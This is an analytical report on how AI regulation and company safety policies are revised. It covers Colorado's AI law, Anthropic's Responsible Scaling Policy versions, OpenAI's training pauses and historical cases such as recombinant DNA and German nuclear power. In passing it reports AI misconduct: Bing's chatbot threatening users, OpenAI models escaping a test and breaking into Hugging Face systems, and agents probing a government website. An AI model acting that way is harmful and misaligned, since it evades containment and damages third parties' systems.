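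A task force spent about a year looking for a compromise, the Alamosa Citizen reported, but the legislature adjourned in May 2025 without one. In August, lawmakers reached a tentative deal on a Sunday and lost it by Monday, mainly over how liable companies should be when their AI discriminates. The Colorado Sun (2025) described shouting in the halls. Lawmakers instead postponed the law to June 30, 2026.

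*Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the state's earlier AI law on April 27, 2026. Lawmakers introduced a replacement four days later. The final votes were 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Governor Polis signed the bill on May 14. Companies will have to tell people when AI materially influences a decision the law covers, explain an unfavorable result within 30 days and offer human review. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

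In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the starting date, but on November 20, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the date as January 1, 2027. Colorado may also be repeating the EU's mistake, because its attorney general has until January 1 to adopt rules on how companies must explain unfavorable results, and companies must start complying the same day.

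The US Chamber of Commerce asked in October for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this promise does not bind the attorney general. The Chamber represents the companies that would have to comply, but it is right that they cannot plan around an unenforceable promise.

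Colorado's delays look more like bargaining than learning. The 2024 law never applied, so nobody could observe what it cost or prevented, and Crenshaw complains that officials still haven't published an estimate of what the new rules will cost. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who led passage of the 2024 law, said large technology companies blocked the August deal because they did not want the liability. Representative Michael Carter, who ran an industry-backed bill, said lawmakers needed time to get it right. Both sides may well have learned something from the task force, and Rodriguez sponsored the replacement. But the two sides disagreed mainly about who should pay when AI discriminates, which better evidence about AI would not have settled.

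### Waiting for proof

Other legislatures have passed no AI law because they want stronger evidence first. Casper and colleagues argue that this demand can perpetuate itself, because often only regulation would produce the missing evidence.

The existing evidence may understate danger for several reasons. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, which leaves out many effects on society. And a good record can mislead when the worst failure has not happened yet, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth.

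Casper and colleagues also draw on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action". S. J. Green, who had led research at British American Tobacco and helped the company play down the risks, later wrote that demanding scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

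This history is weaker evidence than it seems, because both dangers turned out to be real. People who raise false alarms are asked for the same evidence, and in those cases it is right to ask. A company's wish to avoid regulation is a reason to check its arguments, but it doesn't make them wrong.

Casper and colleagues also disagree less with supporters of evidence-based policy than the quotations suggest. Bommasani and colleagues (2024), whom Casper's team criticizes for undisclosed industry ties, ask for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they want governments to start with process rules such as model registration, independent risk assessments and incident reports, which impose lighter burdens and produce the missing evidence. In February 2025, they judged that the EU had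 fully adopted nine of their fifteen proposed measures and the United States one.

California came close to following this advice. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which relies mostly on disclosure.

### Regulating what does not yet exist

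In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) accepts that the risks are real but argues that advocates of safety laws moved too early. To justify restrictions on abilities that no model had yet, they had to describe alarming futures. Some officials came to believe that AI would soon help people make dangerous pathogens. When studies then found that current models offered limited help, the advocates lost credibility they would need later.

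Early laws also burden companies at once, for example with new paperwork, while any benefit comes later and is hard to see. People don't notice when a law prevents a disaster that might have happened in five years. Leicht thinks this imbalance helped create an organized opposition that will be ready for the next bill. He would have put the effort into government AI safety institutes, which provoke less resistance and build expertise for the time when the dangers are clearer.

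Rules written early can also apply to the wrong part of a technology. Caputo points out that the AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to "models". That was a natural word when lawmakers wrote them, but much of the risk may now come from the larger systems and agents built around those models.

Leicht's essay listed language models that could assist large-scale cyberattacks among technologies that did not yet exist. Sixteen months later, Anthropic announced Mythos. The US government then had neither a law for such models nor a strong institute. Its testing office had reportedly been under a stop-work order, and in June officials fell back on export controls. This supports Leicht's view that institutions matter, but it also shows that a government can neglect institutions as easily as it can reject a law. He concedes his argument is weaker if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly.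 It also assumes a legislature can act quickly once the danger is clear, but the EU's AI Act took more than three years from first draft to final text.

### Why outdated rules survive

Some rules are worth keeping even though nobody would adopt them today. Suppose a safeguard costs 100 to build and 5 a year to run, and new evidence shows that it will prevent only 100 in losses over the next ten years. Requiring it now would cost 150, more than the losses it would prevent. But if companies have already built it, keeping it would cost only 50. In the same way, by the time German politicians considered saving the country's last nuclear plants, the operators had long been preparing to close them.

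This reasoning applies only to companies that have already paid. A new competitor would still have to spend 150 on a safeguard that prevents 100 in losses. Established companies may defend the rule for that reason, even if they opposed it at first. Other companies benefit when regulators don't act, and they will defend that too. For example, a company selling hiring software that the AI Act exempts will want the exemption to last.

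Officials also face uneven blame. If they relax a rule and somebody gets hurt, the public knows whom to hold responsible, but hardly anyone misses a useful product that never appeared. With the earlier losses of 1 for a false alarm and 10 for a missed warning, and no switching costs, officials should drop a strict rule once the probability of danger falls below about 9 percent. If they feel only a tenth of the loss from false alarms, they will keep the rule until the probability falls below about 1 percent.

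That bias favors strictness only when people can see the harm. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews that someone could lose out on a loan because of a biased AI model and never know it. But companies complain loudly about the cost of compliance. Officials who respond to blame may therefore be too slow both to relax rules against spectacular disasters and to adopt rules against harm that nobody notices.

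### Is US rulemaking "ossified"?

Procedure can also keep a rule in place. Companies can drop their own promises fairly easily, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. But to repeal a rule, a US agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to them and be ready to defend the result in court, much as it does to make one. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the federal auto safety agency had not adequately justified scrapping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts.

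Many legal scholars believe these demands have "ossified" rulemaking, making it so slow and risky that agencies avoid it. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that court defeats had pushed the same auto safety agency away from setting standards and toward ordering recalls. Thomas McGarity's *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992) added that an agency that has struggled to finish a rule will be reluctant to reopen it, even when circumstances change.

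Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the claim on larger sets of rules. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examined rules that the Interior Department issued between 1950 and 1990. It found that the department kept issuing many rules, and fairly quickly, so ossification seemed less serious and less widespread than other scholars had assumed. Their earlier study of many agencies found that additional procedures did not generally prevent agencies from issuing timely rules.

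Richard Pierce (2012) replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that the Interior Department issues few of the expensive, contested rules that the ossification theory is about. Many routine rules can hide a few important ones that take many years. Counting finished rules also misses those that an agency never tried to write because it expected too much trouble. But the older case for ossification relied heavily on a few troubled agencies, which may be as unrepresentative as Interior.

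Both sides may be right about the rules they studied. A US agency could probably correct a reporting form for AI developers without much difficulty. But if it tried to raise or lower a threshold that decides which companies must pay for expensive safeguards, it should expect the kind of fight Pierce describes.

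## How have AI companies revised their own safety commitments?

A company can rewrite its own safety policy without the procedures that slow a US agency. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The RSP was the first frontier safety framework, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI.

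### Safety levels and the promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) began as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a higher level of ability, it needed stronger safeguards, which Anthropic grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 adds defenses against misuse and theft for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) explains that it described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

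In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic also promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.

The policy always had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version widened this to any case where a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that every commitment was therefore conditional in principle. But the exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic did not correct the many people who thought its promise to pause was binding.

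Anthropic changed smaller promises too. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval between tests to six months. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed its ASL-3 security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and it put ASL-3 into use that month.

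The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists a reason for each change. Anthropic argues that testing every three months left too little time to improve the tests, that dangerous abilities do not arrive in distinct levels, and that the few employees who could steal a model added little to a risk that came mainly from large numbers of users. These arguments are reasonable, but both 2025 changes came just before the company would have had to meet the stricter version.

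### Stricter safeguards on uncertain evidence

Another change in October 2024 made the policy more demanding. Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and required itself to make a positive case that each model was far enough below the thresholds.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without having established that any model had crossed the threshold. It describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick and easy tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

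The new safeguards included classifiers that check both users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic found that it could run ASL-3 at reasonable cost, which made the precaution easier to choose.

The same uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would convince them to act. But a company that tightens its safeguards only because it can't rule out a danger has a much weaker case for asking a whole industry to do the same.

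A second threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company would have to explain how it had reduced the risk from models that pursue harmful goals of their own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling out that it had was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgments than the company liked. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with one that no longer contained the threshold.

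### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own plans include keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. More demanding measures, such as security that could stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

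Anthropic has partly replaced its promise to pause with two new kinds of publication. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but not "hard commitments". The company grades its own progress. For example, it aimed to develop, by January 1, 2027, an internal method that could match all its bug bounty participants combined at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with recent bounties on its biological weapons classifiers.

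Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its public models and from some that it uses only internally. Each must explain why the company believes the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the RSP approve the reports. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must also approve the report.

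Version 3.0 requires outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. A model is highly capable if it could dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security. For now, Anthropic applies this definition only to AI research.

A separate appendix sets out what the company will do in three situations involving competitors.

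| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
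| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first promise applies only if no rival is close behind Anthropic, and the second only if no rival is careless. Neither applies in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic considers likely.

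The new promises also change what happens when the evidence is unclear. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards because of doubt about a model. Under the appendix, it must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Similarly, Williams and Freund say that the old policy started from strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if rivals did not keep up, whereas the new one starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if rivals adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead.

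### Five versions in less than five months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | February 24 | Replaces the promise to pause with Roadmaps, Risk Reports and promises that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2 | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research and states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
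| 3.2 | April 29 | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and gives it the power to approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26 | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Rewrites the research threshold again and limits guaranteed access to fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

Version 3.4 was still the newest version on Anthropic's policy page when the company updated the page on December 2. None of the revisions restored the old promise, so the policy has not swung back and forth. The revisions show that capability thresholds are hard to write, even for the company that builds the models.

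Version 3.0 put the research threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic answered that it meant progress, and gave an example of the difference. If developers use three times as much computation each year and get three times as much out of each unit, effective computation grows ninefold a year. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, so effective computation would grow 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that, because progress may not grow in proportion to effort.

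Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research and there are signs that it will accelerate further. Anthropic added that the second condition is not met if AI tools only keep progress steady while other factors slow it down, even if progress would be far slower without the tools. This exclusion fits the aim of detecting a self-reinforcing acceleration, but it makes the threshold harder to cross.

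The definition of a highly capable model may soon matter, because only such models trigger the required outside review and the two promises to delay. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its earlier rate is almost exactly at the level set by the second condition, and its plausible range includes values above and below that level. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times story, reports that Anthropic activated part of the policy that month. This report is weak evidence that the company thinks a model has crossed the threshold.

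### The argument for dropping the promise

Anthropic mainly argues that the public's safety depends on all developers together. If one company stops while its rivals continue, those with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic conceded in February that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

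Anthropic adds that it did not get the help its original plan had depended on. The tests were too uncertain to produce much agreement about the risks, and governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to put the highest safeguards in place alone. In a report, the research organization RAND describes the security needed to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and expects that developers would need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

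Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a long blog post. Williams and Freund summarize his concern that the old policy gave a company a strong reason to decide that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, since admitting that it had would mean paying for very costly safeguards or halting development. Anthropic's February judgment about Opus 4.6 shows why this is a serious worry. The company called the question subjective, and it would have faced extra duties if it had decided the other way.

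Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. The first was to keep the promise and pause when necessary, at the risk of falling behind. The second was to keep the promise and use the exception, which would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The third was to drop the promise openly and publish more about the dangers. They prefer the third, because they would rather have an honest policy than a strict one that the company will not follow.

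### The argument against it

A promise to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing. If the company can withdraw the promise as that time approaches, others have little reason to rely on it, which is the problem of time inconsistency again. Anthropic announced its change early instead of breaking its promise in the middle of a dangerous release. This was fairer than a sudden exception would have been, but it means nobody found out whether Anthropic would have kept the promise.

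The promise could have been useful even if Anthropic was unlikely to keep it. Williams and Freund note that it made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. They also think that a real pause would have been a credible warning that might have led governments or rivals to act. Calling the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and then justifying the release anyway would not have the same effect.

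Other companies had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's policy, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU drew on those frameworks. Companies that copied its promise to pause now have an excuse to weaken theirs without adding new reports of their own. The legal consequences for Anthropic are smaller because it meets its statutory duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

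Anthropic could have replaced the promise with firmer commitments that don't depend on what competitors do. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum number of safety staff, or a rule that the board must approve any release above a certain level of ability. They also think that a company that considers collective action essential should campaign harder for regulation. They first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but came to view it more favorably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

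Much of the disagreement is about what rivals would do if a leading company stopped. Anthropic assumes they would keep going, while some critics think a pause could shock them or their governments into acting. Neither side had much evidence for its view in February.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI added a similar exception to its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If a rival releases a model with dangerous abilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements for that kind of danger. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

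This clause starts from the full safeguards and requires evidence before OpenAI can relax them, so it is closer to Anthropic's old exception than to version 3.0. Its lower limit is weak, because if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could cut its own substantially and still be more protective. If several companies had the same clause, each could justify cuts by citing the company with the weakest safeguards. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition.

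### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI stopped some work in 2026, although its competitors had not promised to do the same. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model, and slowed work on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*).

On August 18, OpenAI announced a broader pause in some training of its newest models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the preliminary evidence about Astra and a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said its monitoring and security had to stay ahead of the risks of developing models internally. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), it said the measure had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", which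 is vaguer than a halt. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the whole field would need shared standards but OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

The second pause came in late September, when OpenAI decided to stop training its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways while searching federal government websites over the summer. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI expected to pause again as AI developed.

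On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* tied resuming frontier training to stronger containment, including offline environments that OpenAI had attacked with its own strongest models. These attacks are better evidence than a statement of confidence, but the company reporting them wanted to resume training.

Outsiders could check some of what prompted the second pause. Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website, a detail that OpenAI had not confirmed. Training inside a company is much harder to observe. Outsiders also could not have determined when OpenAI had met its condition for resuming, because that condition depended on the company's own confidence.

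### Anthropic delays a model

On November 30, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows users' intentions and human values. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

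Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had triggered the decision. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that developers must slow down enough to proceed safely. It also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

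The delay weakens one argument against version 3.0, because a company without a binding promise to pause can evidently still slow down. It also weakens Anthropic's claim that it could not act alone, at least for delays of a few weeks. We can't infer much from this delay or OpenAI's pauses about what would happen if a leading developer stopped for a year.

### Justified and convenient revisions

A company that changes its safety policy nearly always has an explanation, which may be sincere even when the change is convenient. Some other features of a policy change are harder to produce after the fact than an explanation.

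A company can publish its reasons for a change before it needs them. Anthropic's move to ASL-3 is a good example, because its policy already required the company to show that its models were safely below the threshold. OpenAI had likewise defined the critical level for cybersecurity before Astra approached it, but its September pause had no comparable trigger that outsiders could have predicted. Anthropic explained version 3.0 of its policy on the day it took effect, which its own rules allow. Its exception for careless rivals had been public since 2024, but it applied when a rival had passed a threshold or was about to. Version 3.0 responded to a situation that had not arisen.

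Most of these decisions get no outside review. Anthropic's board approves changes to the RSP after consulting the Trust. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed the main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators could confirm that a company had stopped a training run and read the evidence for resuming before it did so.

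The cost to the company is a useful sign but can mislead. Version 3.0 does poorly on this measure because it removed the most expensive promise in the policy and added reports that cost far less. A six-week delay looks costly, but Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, and the delay may still lose the company sales. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic sometimes accepts short-term costs to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances can force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

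Judging a revision by whether it saves the company money also favors strictness, because relaxing an unnecessary safeguard saves money even when the evidence fully supports the change. In 2024, for example, Anthropic decided that a model's early ability to operate and copy itself without human help no longer required ASL-3. If a model showed this ability, the company would instead run further tests and prepare stronger safeguards faster. The decision saved Anthropic effort, but it may well have been correct.

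Anthropic's policy now includes a better test for such cases. It says the company will try not to make its Roadmap goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". Version 3.0 itself would have trouble passing that test. One of Anthropic's several reasons for the change was that it might be unable to provide the highest safeguards alone, and it had no new evidence that the dangers those safeguards were meant to prevent had shrunk.

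## What do earlier reversals in technology policy show?

Molecular biologists, unlike Anthropic, loosened their restrictions because of new evidence. After they paused some experiments in 1974, they and the US government gradually relaxed the rules as experiments suggested the risk was lower than feared. This history suggests that gradual relaxation tied to experiments lasts, while reversals that follow a shock or an election do not. Three other cases can help test that lesson: German nuclear power, US net neutrality rules, and US funding of research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

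### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources, for example by putting a virus's gene into a bacterium. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists to voluntarily stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria a type of resistance gene that their species lacked. The other attached genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might conceivably spread cancer genes. Nobody knew whether this could happen, because the technique was only a few years old, as Grace notes in a case study.

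In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to replace the pause with precautions matched to the estimated risk. They kept a few experiments off limits because no existing laboratory could contain them safely. They also agreed that protection would be strictest at the start and that scientists would adjust it as methods improved and estimates of the risk changed, but they did not specify which results would justify which changes.

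In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines for the scientists it funded. They had to work at one of four levels of physical containment and, for riskier experiments, use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, dates the guidelines' revision to 1976–78 in his memoir, so work on changing them began the year they came out.

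Specialists then looked for evidence on the feared risk. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, experts on gut infections concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Virologists met in Ascot, England, in January 1978, and the NIH adopted their recommendations with few changes that December. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* adds that the revised guidelines suggested shifting the burden of proof to anyone who wanted special precautions.

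NIH scientists also tested the danger directly by putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice, into *E. coli* and giving the live bacteria to mice. None of the mice became infected, although tiny doses of the virus itself can infect them. The scientists published the results in 1979, and in January 1980 the NIH moved most experiments with the standard strain to its lowest level of containment.

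Critics objected that the team had tested only one virus in one weakened strain, and that some forms of the purified DNA did infect mice when injected. The relaxation wasn't based purely on science either. Many of the experts who advised it wanted to do the research, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how the NIH and European biologists worked together to loosen the US guidelines. Later experience supported their advice. By 1982, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe, and some of the NIH advisory committee's work was winding down.

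The caution delayed some research by years, though nobody has a good estimate of how much harm the delay did. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later called the pause a mistake. But the guidelines have lasted. The NIH did not propose replacing them until August 2026, when its *Request for Comment* (2026) outlined a policy that would cover all biological hazards and cut paperwork for low-risk research.

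### German nuclear power

Germany changed course on nuclear power twice within a year. In 2002, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had banned new plants and capped how much more electricity each existing plant could produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. The government had negotiated the caps with the utilities. In 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's center-right coalition extended the plants' lives by 12 years on average. Three months after the extension took effect, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan.

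Merkel's government had the seven oldest reactors shut down within days, at first for three months. An eighth was already offline. That summer, parliament voted 513 to 79 to keep all eight closed and to shut the other nine by the end of 2022.

Fukushima provided new evidence about nuclear power, but little about how German reactors would perform. Germany's Reactor Safety Commission reported in May 2011 that they were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. Merkel said the accident had changed her mind because even a country as technically advanced as Japan had failed to control the risk. This is a reasonable argument for distrusting official estimates of rare disasters, including Germany's own. She also had political reasons to act, since a large state was about to vote and the Greens were gaining support. Neither the 2002 law nor the extension had specified what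 evidence should lead to a change.

Germany's 2011 decision to phase out nuclear power proved hard to reverse. When Russia cut off gas supplies in 2022, the government extended the operation of the last three reactors by only three and a half months, to April 15, 2023.

Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the nuclear phase-out was largely lawful but that the state owed some utilities compensation. The court protected the amounts of electricity they had negotiated the right to generate under the 2002 phase-out law, as well as investments they had made in reliance on the 2010 extension. It did not protect the extra years, which it treated as a political grant that a later parliament could withdraw. In 2021, the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion, including €1.4 billion to Vattenfall and €880 million to RWE.

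The closures may have cost the public far more. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly power plant data to estimate how plants would have run if the reactors shut after Fukushima had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The 2019 version put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. In the 2022 version, they lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, but still concluded that officials would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

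The result depends on how many deaths the added pollution caused, the value placed on each, and what Germany would have done if it had kept its reactors open. Claudia Kemfert, a German energy economist who supports the phase-out, has argued that nuclear plants hold back renewable energy. If she is right, a comparison that assumes the same growth in renewables overstates the cost. The climate part of the estimate may also be too high, because the EU caps total emissions from power plants, so extra German emissions may partly displace emissions elsewhere. This objection does not apply to the larger part of the estimate, which comes from local air pollution.

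Even if the estimate is right, most of the cost came from closing reactors, which Germany had already decided to do in 2002. Several of the oldest reactors had nearly used up their allotments by 2010 and would have closed soon under the 2002 law. The cost of the reversal alone is closer to the €2.4 billion in compensation, plus whatever Germany lost by closing the plants sooner than that law required.

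### US net neutrality

Net neutrality rules prohibit internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, or favoring those that pay. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can impose them only if broadband counts as a "telecommunications service" under a law that Congress last substantially revised in 1996. If broadband is an "information service", the FCC must regulate it lightly.

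The Federal Communications Commission classified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, under Obama. It voted to reverse that in December 2017, under Trump, and to restore it in April 2024, under Biden. All three votes were 3 to 2, along party lines. Broadband providers sued over the 2024 order, and the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals blocked it before it took effect. The court struck the order down in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), ruling that broadband is an information service.

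Earlier courts had upheld both the 2015 rules and their repeal, because judges then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024, which let the Sixth Circuit decide the law's meaning itself and "end the FCC's vacillations". The change makes it harder for any US agency to reverse its reading of a statute after an election, or to stretch an old statute to cover new evidence. The second limit may hinder officials who want to regulate AI under existing laws.

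The FCC's decisions depended little on new evidence. The commissioners disagreed about what the law meant and whether providers would abuse their position, and none of the orders specified what finding would justify a change. Both sides cited evidence about investment, but the studies conflict.

George Ford (2017), an economist at the Phoenix Center, compared investment in telecommunications with investment in industries where it had previously followed a similar path. He estimated that the threat of the stricter classification cut telecommunications investment by 20 to 30 percent between 2011 and 2015. Christopher Hooton (2020), in *Testing the Economics of the Net Neutrality Debate*, found that the rule changes of 2010, 2015 and 2017 had no effect on investment. Briglauer and colleagues (2022) compared 32 countries and estimated that net neutrality rules reduced investment in fiber-optic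 networks by 22 to 25 percent.

Both American authors had ties to a side in the dispute. The Phoenix Center later filed a brief in the Sixth Circuit case, and Hooton had been chief economist of a trade group for large internet companies. Their results differ mainly because each used a different comparison to guess what providers would have invested without the rules.

Ford's study comes closest to measuring the cost of uncertainty, because nearly all of the period it covers falls before the 2015 rules took effect. But it estimated the effect of a threatened rule, and the study of 32 countries estimated the effect of having one, so neither isolates the cost of switching back and forth. Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* reports that net neutrality laws in some states remained in force after the court ruling. A national provider that already followed California's law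 probably lost or gained less from each federal reversal than the political fight suggests.

### Funding for dangerous pathogen research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or improves an existing one. The controversial kind makes a pathogen deadlier or easier to spread. Supporters say it helps anticipate pandemics and prepare vaccines, while critics fear that an accident could start a pandemic.

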